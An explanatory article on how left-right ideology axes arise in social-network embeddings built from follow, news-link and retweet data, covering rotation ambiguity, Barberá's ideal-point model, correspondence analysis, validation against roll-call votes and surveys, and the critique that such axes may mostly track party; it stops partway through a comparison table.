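# What a Learned Ideology Axis in a Social-Network Embedding Does and Does Not Mean

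## How an embedding of a social network gets its axes

A social-network embedding assigns a list of numbers to every user and account in a network. A computer program chooses the numbers so that together they predict who follows whom. The numbers work like map coordinates, giving each user and account a position, usually in a space with far more than two dimensions. Researchers use embeddings to find communities, and platforms use them to choose which posts and accounts to recommend.

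When a network includes politicians, newspapers and their followers, one direction in its embedding often lines up with left and right, with Democrats towards one end and Republicans towards the other. The program that produces the embedding uses only data on who follows whom, not ballots, survey answers or text. Such a direction is called an axis (many papers write "latent dimension"), and it is an ideology axis if somebody interprets it as running from left to right. Whether it measures what these people believe depends a good deal on how it arose, because the follow data determine less of the axis than one might expect.

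### From follows to positions

The embedding starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each account, with a 1 where the user follows the account and a 0 everywhere else. *Random Walks with Erasure* (Paudel and Bernstein, 2021), which presents a method for making political recommendations more varied, uses a similar table for the items that people share. A 0 is more ambiguous than a 1, since it can mean that the user saw the account and chose not to follow it, never came across it, or was blocked by its owner.

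Next comes a link rule, a formula that turns two positions into the chance of a follow. Smith, Asta and Calder (2017), in *The Geometry of Continuous Latent Space Models for Network Data*, give the general form:

log-odds that *i* links to *j* = α + s(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the two positions, α sets how common links are overall, and s is a score for how similar the positions are. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a link and the chance of no link, so a higher value means a more likely link. Two choices of s are most common. Under the closeness rule, s is minus the distance between the positions, so nearby pairs are more likely to link. Under the dot-product rule, s is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, so positions (a, b) and (c, d) have a score of ac + bd.

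The rules sound alike and can disagree badly. Put a user at 1 on a single line, one account at 1 and another at 3. By closeness, the user should prefer the account at 1, which sits right on top of them. By dot product the scores are 1 and 3, and the account at 3 wins. If the line runs from centre to left, the closeness rule sends a mildly left-wing user to mildly left-wing politicians, and the dot-product rule sends the same user to the firebrands. In an illustration by Smith and colleagues with five random points, the pair that comes second of ten by distance comes eighth by dot product. They also give the identity that connects the two:

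zᵢ · zⱼ = ½ (|zᵢ|² + |zⱼ|² − distance²)

The two rules differ only in how they treat the lengths |zᵢ| and |zⱼ|, so they would rank the pairs in the same order if every position were equally far from the origin. A score far out on an axis therefore means different things under the two rules, and a chart of the scores rarely shows which rule produced them.

Most models also include intercepts, numbers that account for how active each user is and how popular each account is. Some accounts have millions of followers whatever their politics, and some users follow thousands of accounts. *Modeling Bipartite Dynamic Networks* (Luo, 2026), a paper on tables whose rows and columns are different kinds of actor, adds an intercept for each row and each column to the dot product. The positions then only have to explain the remaining pattern of follows.

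### Why people with similar follows land together

The program uses a few numbers per user to reproduce a very long row of 1s and 0s. If two users follow the same accounts, the easiest solution is to give them nearly the same position, and the program does so whether or not they know of each other. Luo explains that the smallest such pattern is a four-cycle, in which two users both follow the same two accounts. Millions of overlapping four-cycles pull users into clusters, and an axis is often the line between two large clusters.

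Homophily is the usual explanation for why the clusters relate to politics. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review, defines it as contact between similar people at a higher rate than between dissimilar ones. The review distinguishes value homophily, which is based on attitudes and beliefs, from status homophily, which is based on characteristics like race, age, religion, education and occupation. It finds that the deepest divides in the United States are along race and ethnicity, and that value homophily often derives from social position. In one national sample, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named someone of another race, less than a seventh of the diversity that random choice would produce.

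They also separate baseline homophily, which comes from who is available to meet, from inbreeding homophily, which is any sorting beyond that. Inbreeding homophily also reflects clubs, workplaces and correlated traits, so it doesn't prove preference. A user in rural Texas may follow three Republican politicians out of agreement or because those three represent the district, and the table has the same 1s in both cases.

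Experiments show that politics causes some of the sorting. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, built ten human-looking accounts, five Democratic and five Republican, and had them follow a politically balanced set of users. Users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. An earlier experiment they cite found people roughly three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their party. The test accounts also reposted partisan news, so people may have reacted to the content as much as to the label. But in a survey version, where the profiles had no posts, Twitter users were about three times as likely to say they would block the other side's profile as a neutral one. A party label alone is enough to remove some links from the table.

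The closeness rule has homophily built in. *A Review of Latent Space Models for Social Networks* (2020) points out that distance-based models produce it naturally, because nearness raises the chance of a link by definition. Finding that neighbours on the map follow similar accounts is therefore not a discovery about people. A good fit is also weak evidence for any particular meaning of the axes. *Statistical inference on random dot product graphs* (Athreya, Fishkind and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the dot-product rule, explains that with enough dimensions the rule can closely approximate practically any network whose links form independently given the positions. It could therefore fit a network that has nothing to do with ideology just as well.

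### Six users and four accounts

A table small enough to work by hand shows where an axis comes from and how much of it the data do not determine. In this table, users 1 to 3 follow accounts L1 and L2, and users 4 to 6 follow R1 and R2.

| | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Users 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The standard tool for fitting the dot-product rule is the singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern gives every user and every account a score, and each entry in the pattern is the user's score times the account's score. A pattern's size, called its singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The largest pattern becomes the first axis, the next largest the second, and so on.

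This table needs two patterns, and the two blocks are a natural choice. The first pattern has 1s in the cells pairing users 1 to 3 with L1 and L2, and the second has 1s in the cells pairing users 4 to 6 with R1 and R2. All other cells are 0. Each pattern contains six 1s, so its size is √6, about 2.45. On these axes, one coordinate means "belongs to the left block" and the other means "belongs to the right block".

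The table can also be split into two other patterns. The first is ½ in all 24 cells, and the second is +½ where user and account are on the same side and −½ where they are not. They add up to 1 where the sides match and 0 where they don't, which is the original table. Both patterns have size √(24 × ¼) = √6. The first axis is now overall activity, which is the same for everyone, and the second is left minus right.

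Only the second description contains something that looks like an ideology axis, and the two fit equally well. *Sparse and Orthogonal Low-rank Collective Matrix Factorization (solrCMF)* (2024) gives the general rule: when several singular values are equal, any perpendicular axes that span the same space will serve. The choice is therefore wider than two. Start from the block description and turn all the positions together, users and accounts alike:

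| Turn | Users 1–3, L1, L2 | Users 4–6, R1, R2 | First axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | left block |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | (−0.50, 0.87) | a blend with no obvious name |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | left minus right |

In every row, the dot product is 1 between a user and an account on the same side and 0 between a user and an account on opposite sides (up to rounding). Rotating all positions together can leave every prediction unchanged, so the data do not fix the axes. This is called rotation ambiguity. *Bootstrapping Networks with Latent Space Structure* (2019) states the same limit for dot-product networks in general, where positions can be recovered at best up to a rotation or reflection.

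Real tables almost never produce an exact tie, so software returns one answer and the analyst may not notice that there was a choice. But a single user can determine whether a left-right axis appears at all. If a seventh user follows L1 and L2, the sizes become √8 and √6, and the decomposition returns the two blocks. If the seventh user follows all four accounts instead, the sizes become √10 and √6, the first axis is activity, and the second is left minus right. Ranking patterns by size is only a convention of the decomposition. Under the dot-product rule, the turned positions still make the same predictions when the sizes differ.

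Extra statistical assumptions can pick out one rotation. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which is about a model that places images and captions in one space, proves that a procedure called Varimax finds a unique rotation, apart from the order of the axes. The proof requires the coordinates to be independent and heavy-tailed, with a kurtosis (a measure of how much extreme values dominate) above 3. Politics with two camps is close to the opposite case, because a coordinate that takes two values equally often has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. Varimax looks for the rotation that makes the squared coordinates as uneven as possible, so on the six-user table it would choose the two blocks, which is the version without a left-right axis.

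A more ordinary solution is to add intercepts. Every user in the table follows half of the accounts, and half of the users follow each account. A model with intercepts in effect subtracts that ½ from each cell, leaving +½ where the user and account are on the same side and −½ where they are on opposite sides. Describing what remains takes one pattern, left minus right, instead of two. The same is true of the lopsided table with four users on the left. So the familiar left-right axis results partly from the decision to remove activity and popularity first.

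On the cleaned-up axis, a user who follows all four accounts scores exactly 0, and so does a user who follows none of them. Neither is necessarily a moderate. The first might be a reporter who covers Congress, and the second might have joined the network to follow football.

Intercepts remove the ambiguity here only because a single pattern is left. With two or more, the positions can rotate again, and Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, a paper on ranking content so that it appeals across divides, say platforms usually keep hundreds or thousands. A left-right direction in such a space need not line up with any single coordinate.

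### Sign, scale and what survives a turn

Even with a single axis, the sign and scale are also arbitrary. Multiplying every user score and every account score by −1 leaves all the products the same, so the follows don't determine whether left-wing users get negative or positive scores. As Luo notes, multiplying all the row positions by any nonzero constant and dividing all the column positions by it doesn't change the fit either. The scores therefore have no units, though a user at 2 is still twice as far from zero as a user at 1.

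Under the closeness rule, the follows do not fix where zero lies either. *Modeling heterogeneity in random graphs through latent space models* (2014) lists rotation, reflection and translation as changes to the positions that are undetectable from the data. Researchers settle the orientation and zero point by hand. In *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, Barberá estimated the politics of Twitter users from the political accounts they follow. He started the estimation with left-wing politicians at −1 and right-wing politicians at +1 so that the scale would face the expected way. This is sensible and does not harm the estimates, but it means that he knew beforehand which end was which.

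Rotating the map preserves all distances and angles, so users 1 to 3 are together, and apart from users 4 to 6, at 0°, 30° and 45°. The direction from one cluster to the other rotates with the map, so it still connects them. But someone has to choose which clusters to connect. Calling the direction left-right also requires knowing that L1 is a left-wing account and R1 a right-wing one, because the arithmetic would be the same if they were a baking channel and a fishing channel.

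### How the first axis came to be called ideology

Reading an axis this way predates social media. In 1982–83 the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began to place members of the US Congress on a map using only their recorded votes, known as roll calls. Their method, NOMINATE, and its later version DW-NOMINATE (for "dynamic, weighted") give each legislator an ideal point, a position inferred from choices, and give each vote two points, one for the outcome if it passes and one if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for the nearer outcome, with some randomness, and the program looks for the positions that make the actual votes most probable. This is the closeness rule with votes in place of follows. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed the whole record from 1789 to 1985 and found one predominant axis and, at times, a significant but lesser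 second one. The ideological label came before the results. In *NOMINATE*, a short history of the method, Poole writes that he had set out to measure ideology and had decided that spatial models were the right way to do it. His history also shows how much the method affects the positions. From the same votes, Dennis Kucinich, a Democrat who was strongly pro-labour and voted against abortion, came out as the third most liberal of 438 House members under Poole's earlier program, but at a centre-left −0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1, under NOMINATE.

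Voteview, which now maintains and publishes the scores, is careful about the label. Its *About the project* page explains that closeness on the map shows how similar two voting records are, and its *Member Ideology* page describes the first axis as "often interpreted as economic liberalism-conservatism". Bonica (2016), in *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions*, says more directly that ideology is the researcher's interpretation and that no part of the model is designed to measure it. The model finds whatever line best predicts the votes. According to *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a help page on the scores that draws on work by Aldrich and colleagues, when the parties disagree about several things at once, the main axis becomes a composite of whatever splits them. Recommender research has nonetheless adopted the scale, and Paudel and Bernstein cite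 Poole and Rosenthal as the seminal work behind their own left-right positions for Twitter users.

### What a left-right score could stand for

"Ideology" in the strict sense means a person's policy beliefs and how they are connected. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 described belief systems as ideas "bound together by some form of constraint or functional interdependence". Where constraint is strong, someone who knows your view on the minimum wage can guess your view on health care. Bonica measured constraint among legislators by comparing their ratings from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, with their ratings from NARAL, an abortion-rights group. The correlation is 0.70 across all members, but only 0.43 among Democrats and 0.37 among Republicans, so much of what looks like a coherent ideology across all members is the gap between the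 two parties.

Party identity is the side a person belongs to and roots for, and someone can hold it firmly with few policy views or with unorthodox ones. Ovadya and Thorburn make a related distinction about whole societies, between differences over policy and emotional dislike of the other party, which can rise or fall separately. The blocking experiments bear more on emotional dislike than on policy differences. Self-description, by contrast, is the word people choose when a survey asks whether they are liberal, moderate or conservative. A person who favours higher taxes on the rich may still answer "conservative" because of church, family or region.

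A score could also reflect whom a person knows and whom they expect to be watching. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* found that US Twitter users who thought their followers were politically like-minded shared more news that suited their side, and its follow-up experiments point to the audience as a cause. Two people with the same beliefs but different followers would therefore have different sharing records. Following an account is most directly a decision about attention. Barberá treats attention as a scarce resource and assumes that people mostly give it to politicians they agree with. That is surely right for many users, but not for reporters who have to follow politicians on every side.

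In the United States today these things go together often enough that a single axis can track all of them, so it is hard to settle what the axis means by looking at a map. There are four main readings. Some researchers hold that the axis measures ideology, because people choose accounts whose politics they share. Others think it records which party a person sides with in the country, platform and period the data come from. A third view is that a large part of it reflects popularity and network position, meaning how many followers an account has and which crowd a user belongs to. The most sceptical reading is that the axis means nothing in particular until somebody matches it to an outside measure, such as expert ratings of the parties.

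## The view that the axis measures ideology

The case for ideology starts from an old idea in the study of voting, that people prefer politicians whose positions are close to their own. A long record of whom somebody supports therefore indicates roughly where that person stands. Poole and Rosenthal applied this idea to roll calls, Bonica to campaign donations, and Barberá to Twitter follows, in a 2015 article whose approach much of the later work on ideology in social networks copies or adapts. Proponents of this view argue that many follows together provide a measurement, even if a single follow reveals little. They argue that it can be called ideology because it agrees with measures that other researchers built from votes, surveys, donations and expert opinion.

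### Barberá's model

The model places users and political accounts on a single line and gives the log-odds of a follow:

log-odds that user *i* follows account *j* = αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)²

The user's ideal point is θᵢ and the account's is φⱼ. The user is less likely to follow the account when these points are farther apart, and γ sets how steeply the probability falls with distance. The intercept αⱼ represents the account's popularity, which also rises when a politician tweets a lot, and βᵢ represents the user's interest in politics.

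Suppose γ is 1 and a left-wing user at −1 has an interest term of −2. The log-odds that this user follows an obscure congressman at −1, with a popularity of 0, are −2, which is a 12% chance. An equally obscure congressman at +1 is two units away, which lowers the log-odds by 4 and the chance to about 0.25%. For a president at +1 with a popularity of 3, the chance is about 5%. A right-wing user at +1 with the same interest in politics would be 48 times as likely as the left-wing user to follow the obscure right-wing congressman, but only 15 times as likely to follow the president. Following an obscure politician is therefore stronger evidence of a user's position on the axis than following a famous one.

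The model also assumes that, given these numbers, each follow is a separate decision. If someone follows ten Republicans at once from a friend's list, the model counts that as ten separate decisions.

Although following a politician is free, Barberá treats it as a costly signal of ideology, because each follow uses up scarce attention and posts from a politician you disagree with are unpleasant to read. He concedes that a follow takes much less commitment than a donation or a vote in Congress. But he points out that Twitter is both a social network and a news source, and that research on each predicts the same behaviour. People prefer contacts who are like them (homophily) and news that supports their opinions ("selective exposure"). On this account the followers act as a huge panel of experts, each of whom rates a few politicians by following them or not. It therefore doesn't bother him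 that Twitter users are younger and richer than the average American, since people who follow politics closely make better raters.

Data on who follows whom don't determine the scale's direction, zero point or units, so Barberá sets them himself. He chooses starting values that set the direction, then sets the average user to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A score of +1 therefore means one standard deviation to the right of the average user in the sample. The average user isn't necessarily in the middle of the electorate, and most users in his US sample were liberal.

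### A short list of political accounts

The most important decision, the choice of accounts, comes before any estimation. An earlier team had taken the whole Twitter network and let clusters emerge. Barberá decided against this because people also sort themselves by traits unrelated to politics. In a footnote he warns that the whole network would be too big to compute and that "the resulting latent dimension might not be ideology". In another he writes that the model "is agnostic regarding the interpretation of the latent dimension", and that the interpretation depends on the accounts included. So he chose politicians, think tanks and news outlets with a clear ideological profile, including recognisable figures at the extremes as well as ordinary partisans.

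A defender can reply that his choice of accounts doesn't build in the answer, because every questionnaire limits its topic in the same way. A pollster who wants to measure ideology asks about taxes and abortion and leaves out football, and nobody calls that rigging the result. The choice of accounts determines the topic, but users' positions still depend on whom they follow. This reply has merit, though a list made up largely of Democrats and Republicans could also measure which party people like.

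The United States list had 318 political accounts, each with more than 5,000 followers. Almost 33 million users followed at least one of them. Barberá kept only users who lived in the country, had at least 25 followers, and had sent at least 100 tweets, including one in the past six months. They also had to follow three or more of the political accounts and have mentioned Obama or Romney at least three times in the three months before the 2012 election. That left 301,537 people, under 1% of those users. His tests validate the scores of this group, and the method has much less information about a user who follows only one political account.

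### Checks against votes, surveys and donations

Barberá compared the American scores with several outside measures:

| Whom the scores describe | Outside measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| House members | Roll-call scores (DW-NOMINATE) | 0.941 |
| Senators | Roll-call scores | 0.954 |
| Republican members of Congress only | Roll-call scores | 0.546 |
| Democratic members of Congress only | Roll-call scores | 0.610 |
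| Median user in each state | Liberal opinion on issues, from surveys | 0.876 |
| Median user in each state | Obama's share of the 2012 two-party vote | 0.785 |
| 2,707 users whose donations he could trace | Ideal points estimated from donations | 0.80 |

The two correlations above 0.94 are the least informative, because they cover 231 members of Congress who fall into two well-separated clusters, and a score that recorded only party would also correlate highly. The within-party correlations are a harder test. They are well above zero, so follows carry information about who is a moderate, but they correspond to only 30% of the variation in roll-call scores among Republicans and 37% among Democrats. A different way of scoring the same kind of votes gave within-party correlations of 0.542 and 0.675. Whether this is enough to support the word "ideology" is disputed.

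Barberá relies more on the state-level comparison. If the axis mostly measured party, the median user's score in each state should correlate better with the Obama vote than with opinion on issues, but it correlates better with opinion. This is the article's most direct evidence that the axis measures ideology rather than partisanship. It is only suggestive, though, because there are about fifty data points and both correlations are high.

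Donation records answer the objection that following an account takes little commitment, since giving to a campaign costs money. Barberá matched users to these records by name and by postcode or county. Of the 1,649 matched users on the left side of the scale, 98% had given to Democrats, and of the 1,058 on the right side, 90% had given to Republicans. He also matched 2,462 users to Ohio's voter file, which shows the party under which people registered at each election since 2000. Most registered Republicans scored to the right of most registered Democrats. People whose Democratic registrations outnumbered their Republican ones by five or more scored much further left than people with mostly Republican registrations. Both tests show that the score places individual citizens, as well as politicians, on the correct side. Neither test can show much about beliefs, because the outside measure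 is a choice of party. The 0.80 in the table is better evidence about beliefs, since it compares two graded scales.

Individual placements mostly look right too. Jon Huntsman, a moderate who ran for the Republican nomination in 2012, was placed among the most liberal Republicans, and the radio host Rush Limbaugh was among the most conservative accounts outside party politics. Users who call themselves conservative in their profiles scored to the right of self-described independents, who scored to the right of self-described liberals, though the groups overlapped somewhat.

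Countries with many parties offer a better test, because ordering their parties from left to right takes more than separating two sides. Barberá ran the model separately in Britain, Spain, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands and compared the results with the 2010 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place each party. Parties with similar ideologies mostly landed near each other and in about the right order. In Spain, the model put the Socialists to the left of the conservative People's Party, with a new centrist party between them. The errors were mostly at the extremes. The German party Die Linke, the Dutch Socialist Party and the Dutch radical-right Party for Freedom all came out closer to the centre than the experts placed them. Britain's Liberal Democrats landed in almost the same position as the Conservatives, which Barberá suggests may reflect their coalition government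 at the time. That explanation is a problem for the ideology reading, because a coalition changes who works together faster than it changes people's beliefs.

His general explanation for the misses is that the model returns whichever line accounts for the most variation in follows. In the United States, economic and social views are correlated, so one line describes both well. Most European countries need two lines, and a single axis combines them. Briatte and Gallic (2015) repeated the exercise for over 1,000 French politicians, and their results agreed with existing measures of the French party space.

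### Correspondence analysis replaces the slow model

Barberá's estimation method was slow because it draws repeated random samples of every unknown number in the model until the averages settle. He had to fit the 318 accounts on a subsample of 10,000 users first, then score everybody else one at a time. In *Tweeting from left to right* (2015), Barberá, Jost and colleagues wanted scores for 3.8 million users, so they used correspondence analysis, an older technique for finding axes in a table of counts.

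The identity that connects the closeness and dot-product rules shows why the swap makes sense. Applied to the distance term in the model, it gives:

−γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)² = 2γθᵢφⱼ − γθᵢ² − γφⱼ²

The last two terms each depend on only one user or one account, so the intercepts can absorb them. That leaves the product θᵢφⱼ, which is the dot-product rule on one axis. Once you have removed what activity and popularity explain, finding the ideal points amounts to finding the single product pattern that best fits the remainder, which a singular value decomposition does in one step. Correspondence analysis matches the model only approximately, because it works on shares of follows and the model works on log-odds.

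In the six-user table, users 1 to 3 follow L1 and L2, and users 4 to 6 follow R1 and R2. If all six also follow a fifth account, P, there are 18 follows in total.

1. Divide every cell by the total, so that each follow becomes 1/18. Call the result pᵢⱼ.
2. Add up the rows and columns. Each user has a row share rᵢ of 1/6. Each of the four partisan accounts has a column share cⱼ of 1/6, and P has 1/3.
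3. Multiply the two shares to get the value that activity and popularity alone would predict. For user 1 and L1 this is 1/36, and for user 1 and P it is 1/18.
4. Compute the standardised residual, (pᵢⱼ − rᵢcⱼ) / √(rᵢcⱼ). It is +1/6 where user and account are on the same side, −1/6 where they are on opposite sides, and exactly 0 for everyone's follow of P.
5. Run the singular value decomposition on the residuals. Only one pattern remains, left minus right.
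6. Divide each user's score by √rᵢ. Users 1 to 3 end up at one end, with a score of 1, and users 4 to 6 at the other, with −1. The sign is arbitrary as usual.

Account P has no effect on anyone else's position. In this sense, as *Growing polarisation around climate change on social media* (2021) puts it, the residuals account for users' activity and influencers' popularity. P's own position is 0 whatever its politics.

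Researchers then extend the axis to people who follow few politicians. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023), a study of polarised posts on Twitter, uses the three-stage method of Barberá, Jost and colleagues. It first fits the axis on 6,107 users who followed ten or more of 882 clearly political accounts. It then adds 788 other accounts that the most liberal and most conservative fifths of those users tended to follow. Finally, it places all remaining users on the axis, in effect by averaging the scores of the accounts each one follows and rescaling the result. *estimateIdeology2*, a function in a free software package, does this last stage for any Twitter user, using the account scores from the 2015 paper. Much of the method's popularity comes from this convenience, since a researcher with a list of follows can get an ideology score in seconds without fitting a model.

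Shen, Bail and Volfovsky (2026), in *Enhancing joint ideal point estimation strategies with Twitter social networks*, note that scores from correspondence analysis correlate highly with those from the slow model. In the 2015 study, Barberá, Jost and colleagues analyzed nearly 150 million tweets on 12 subjects. They found that people passed on information mainly from users with similar scores when the subject was the 2012 election or the 2013 government shutdown, but not when it was the Boston Marathon bombing or the Super Bowl. If the axis only recorded which social group people belong to, one would expect the same pattern in tweets about the Super Bowl.

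The method is well suited to Britain because party discipline leaves little variation in how members of Parliament vote. *Estimating Ideal Points of British MPs Through Their Social Media Followership* (Gaughan, 2023) applies correspondence analysis to the followers of 591 MPs and compares the scores with ratings by 70 academics. Among people who followed at least three MPs, the correlation was 0.97 overall, 0.91 for Conservatives and 0.86 for Labour members. The within-party correlations are much higher than the American ones, but the academics rated only 30 MPs, 13 from each main party. The results also depend on which followers are included. When people who followed only one MP were included, the Conservative correlation fell to 0.06, because very casual followers provide little information about an MP's views. It also fell when the sample was limited to people who followed hundreds of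 MPs, since following everybody provides no information about any one MP's views.

Gaughan's scores also predicted whether Conservative MPs endorsed Liz Truss or Rishi Sunak in the 2022 leadership contest. This is some of the best evidence that the axis measures ideology, because all the MPs compared belong to the same party. But the first axis captured only 3.6% of the variance in the table of follows, so something else explains most of who follows whom. Gaughan also had to leave Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish nationalists out of the fitting and add them afterwards, because including them shifted the positions of MPs outside England towards a nationalist cluster. As with Barberá's short list, the axis looks like ideology partly because the researcher removed a competing pattern.

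### News links and retweets give similar scores

If the axis reflects people's beliefs, it should also show up in their other behavior, and it does. *News Sharing on Social Media* (Eady, Bonneau and colleagues, 2024) counted how often each person tweeted links to each of 220 national news sites, instead of using follows. Its model has the same form as Barberá's, except that it predicts a count instead of a yes or no. It has a term for how much news a person shares, a term for how popular a site is, and a penalty for the squared distance between the person and the site. An extra term allows for links to some sites being more informative about a person's position, since a link to a partisan site is a clearer signal than a link to a wire service. The study left out links inside quoted tweets, because people often quote tweets to mock them.

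Among members of Congress, the news scores correlate at 0.96 with roll-call scores. Within parties, the correlations are 0.76 for Democratic senators, 0.61 for Republican senators, 0.51 for House Democrats and 0.58 for House Republicans. The main version of the model uses each politician's party as an input, so a clean split between the parties would be unsurprising. But when Eady and colleagues removed that input, the two parties still overlapped by only 3%.

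In some cases where news scores and roll-call scores disagree, the news scores seem more accurate. The "Squad" (Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib) are among the most left-wing members of Congress, and their news links place them to the left of 99% of it. Their votes place them among centrist Democrats, probably because they sometimes vote against their own leadership from the left. This is a problem for treating roll calls as the standard for ideology, and a within-party correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 may partly reflect errors in the roll-call scores.

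The comparison for ordinary people used a survey. Of 1,341 respondents who tweeted during the 2016 campaign, 481 had shared at least five news stories. Their news scores correlated at 0.73, on average, with three survey measures: answers to eight policy questions, self-placement on the ideological scale, and strength of party attachment. The survey measures correlated with one another at 0.64, so the news score agrees with them about as well as they agree among themselves. Because the 0.73 is an average over all three measures, it can't show whether the score tracks policy views or party attachment more closely.

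The news scores and the follow scores do differ in one respect. When Eady and colleagues scored the same users both ways, the news version put a large group of users to the left of every member of Congress, and the follow version did not. They explain that follows capture how users perceive politicians, while links capture what users and politicians themselves do. Another reason may be that follows alone don't determine where users stand relative to politicians. In Barberá's model, shifting all the politicians along the line by the same amount leaves every predicted follow unchanged if the terms for each politician's popularity and each user's interest are adjusted to compensate. The model fixes the relative position of the two groups only by assuming that popularity and interest each have a bell-shaped distribution unrelated to position. The shift doesn't affect the order of the politicians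 or the order of the users. But Barberá presents the common scale for voters and legislators as a main attraction of the method, and it is the part of the result that the follows determine least.

Retweets are the other common source of data. Rao, Wang and Lerman (2025), in *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights*, needed ideology scores that didn't depend on what people said about abortion, so they fitted Barberá's equation to retweets of 2,200 political figures. For 32,000 users, the results correlated at 0.91 with follow-based scores. That comparison covers about 8% of the 392,691 users they scored, so the agreement may be weaker for the rest. State averages correlated at 0.86 with the Republican share of the 2020 vote. *Shifting Polarization and Twitter News Influencers between two U.S. Presidential Elections* (2021) applied correspondence analysis to the retweets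 of 751,311 users in 2016 and over 2 million in 2020. In both years, the scores correlated above 0.90 with a separate estimate of each user's average leaning.

Retweets and follows only partly overlap. Barberá counted 460,000 users who retweeted Obama in the months before the 2012 election, and a third of them did not follow him. So three different habits produce much the same ordering of people. Those who hold this view see shared beliefs as the obvious common cause. Party loyalty would also produce this pattern, so their argument depends heavily on the within-party results.

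### The method in 2025 and 2026

The procedure is now routine, often with retweets in place of follows. *Ideology and polarization set the agenda on social media* (2024) uses the same steps and gives each influencer the median score of the people who retweet them. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), a study of how X's algorithm affects visibility, calls the technique "a proven method" and applies it to replies about the 2024 US election. That claim is too strong for replies. People mostly retweet what they like, but they often reply to argue, and in those cases the assumption that closeness produces contact fails. *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* (2024) repeats Barberá's warning that the choice of influencers strongly affects the result. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of X's Community Notes, observes that almost all of these models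 report one dominant partisan score.

Zero on the axis represents the average user, so it shifts when the mix of users changes. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) estimated that Twitter lost left-leaning active users and gained right-leaning ones between 2020 and 2024, while Bluesky leaned strongly left and Truth Social far right. Someone whose opinions hadn't changed could therefore get a different score on each platform, or on the same platform four years later.

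The account scores also go out of date. Many studies still use a reference list of 1,186 political accounts with follower data from 2015. Shen and colleagues recomputed the scores with 2022 data and found that Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton had each moved about halfway towards zero. They doubt that the politicians had changed that much and suspect that the politicians' audiences had become more mixed. An updated list of 933 accounts moved some Democratic survey participants from the conservative side to the liberal side, but some self-described Democrats still had clearly conservative scores. Under the 2015 list, 18% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans had scores that contradicted their stated party. Most of them were weakly attached to their party and had scores near the middle. An ideology measure should place weak partisans there, but a noisy measure of party would too.

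Shen and colleagues keep the assumption of a single ideological axis but estimate people's positions from the words in their tweets as well as from follows. The combined scores separate Democratic and Republican elites more clearly than scores from follows alone. They also place figures such as Hillary Clinton and Tucker Carlson, who looked moderate for their side based on follows, nearer the ends of the axis.

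## The view that the axis measures party and setting

A score built from Twitter follows agrees closely with a score built from votes in Congress, and both separate Democrats from Republicans almost perfectly. Critics of the ideology reading suspect that the scores agree because both separate the parties. In their view, the axis reflects a person's party and the peculiarities of the setting that produced the data, such as a social network where people follow politicians for entertainment or a legislature where leaders decide what comes to a vote.

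### How high a correlation party alone can produce

Suppose there are two parties of equal size, with Democrats centred on −1 and Republicans on +1, and two measures that both place these centres correctly. Within each party, scores on each measure have a standard deviation of 0.3. Let r be the within-party correlation, which is the correlation between the two measures among members of the same party.

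The pooled correlation, which covers everyone at once, is the covariance of the two measures divided by their variance. Each party's centre lies one unit from the overall average, so the gap between the parties adds 1 to the variance and 1 to the covariance. The spread inside the parties adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance and 0.09r to the covariance. This gives:

pooled correlation = (1 + 0.09r) / 1.09

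If the within-party correlation r between the two measures is 0, their pooled correlation across parties is still 0.92. Raising r to 0.5 increases the pooled correlation only to 0.96. Even if r is −1, so that the measures rank the members of each party in exactly opposite orders, the pooled correlation is 0.83.

These figures depend on how much the parties overlap. For a spread of s, the formula becomes (1 + s²r) / (1 + s²):

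| Spread within each party | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Members of Congress are near the top row. Barberá's figures for the House fit a within-party spread of about 0.4, and at that spread party alone would give a correlation of 0.86. Only the increase from 0.86 to his 0.94 comes from agreement about members' positions within each party.

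### Six measures of the same candidates

Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, made the within-party comparison for six measures of where congressional candidates stand. The measures were Barberá's Twitter scores, Bonica's donor scores, and scores based on votes in state legislatures, an issue questionnaire from the voter-information group Project Vote Smart, survey respondents' perceptions, and expert ratings. The researchers who developed these measures all say they capture ideology.

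All six typically put candidates in the right party more than 95% of the time. Within parties, though, the average correlation between two of the measures was 0.57 for Democrats and 0.42 for Republicans. One measure therefore accounts for about 33% of the variation in another among Democrats, and about 18% among Republicans. The Twitter scores did slightly worse than average:

| Twitter scores compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
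|---|---|---|
| Issue questionnaire | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Votes in state legislatures | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Donor scores | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Survey respondents' perceptions | 0.73 | 0.44 |
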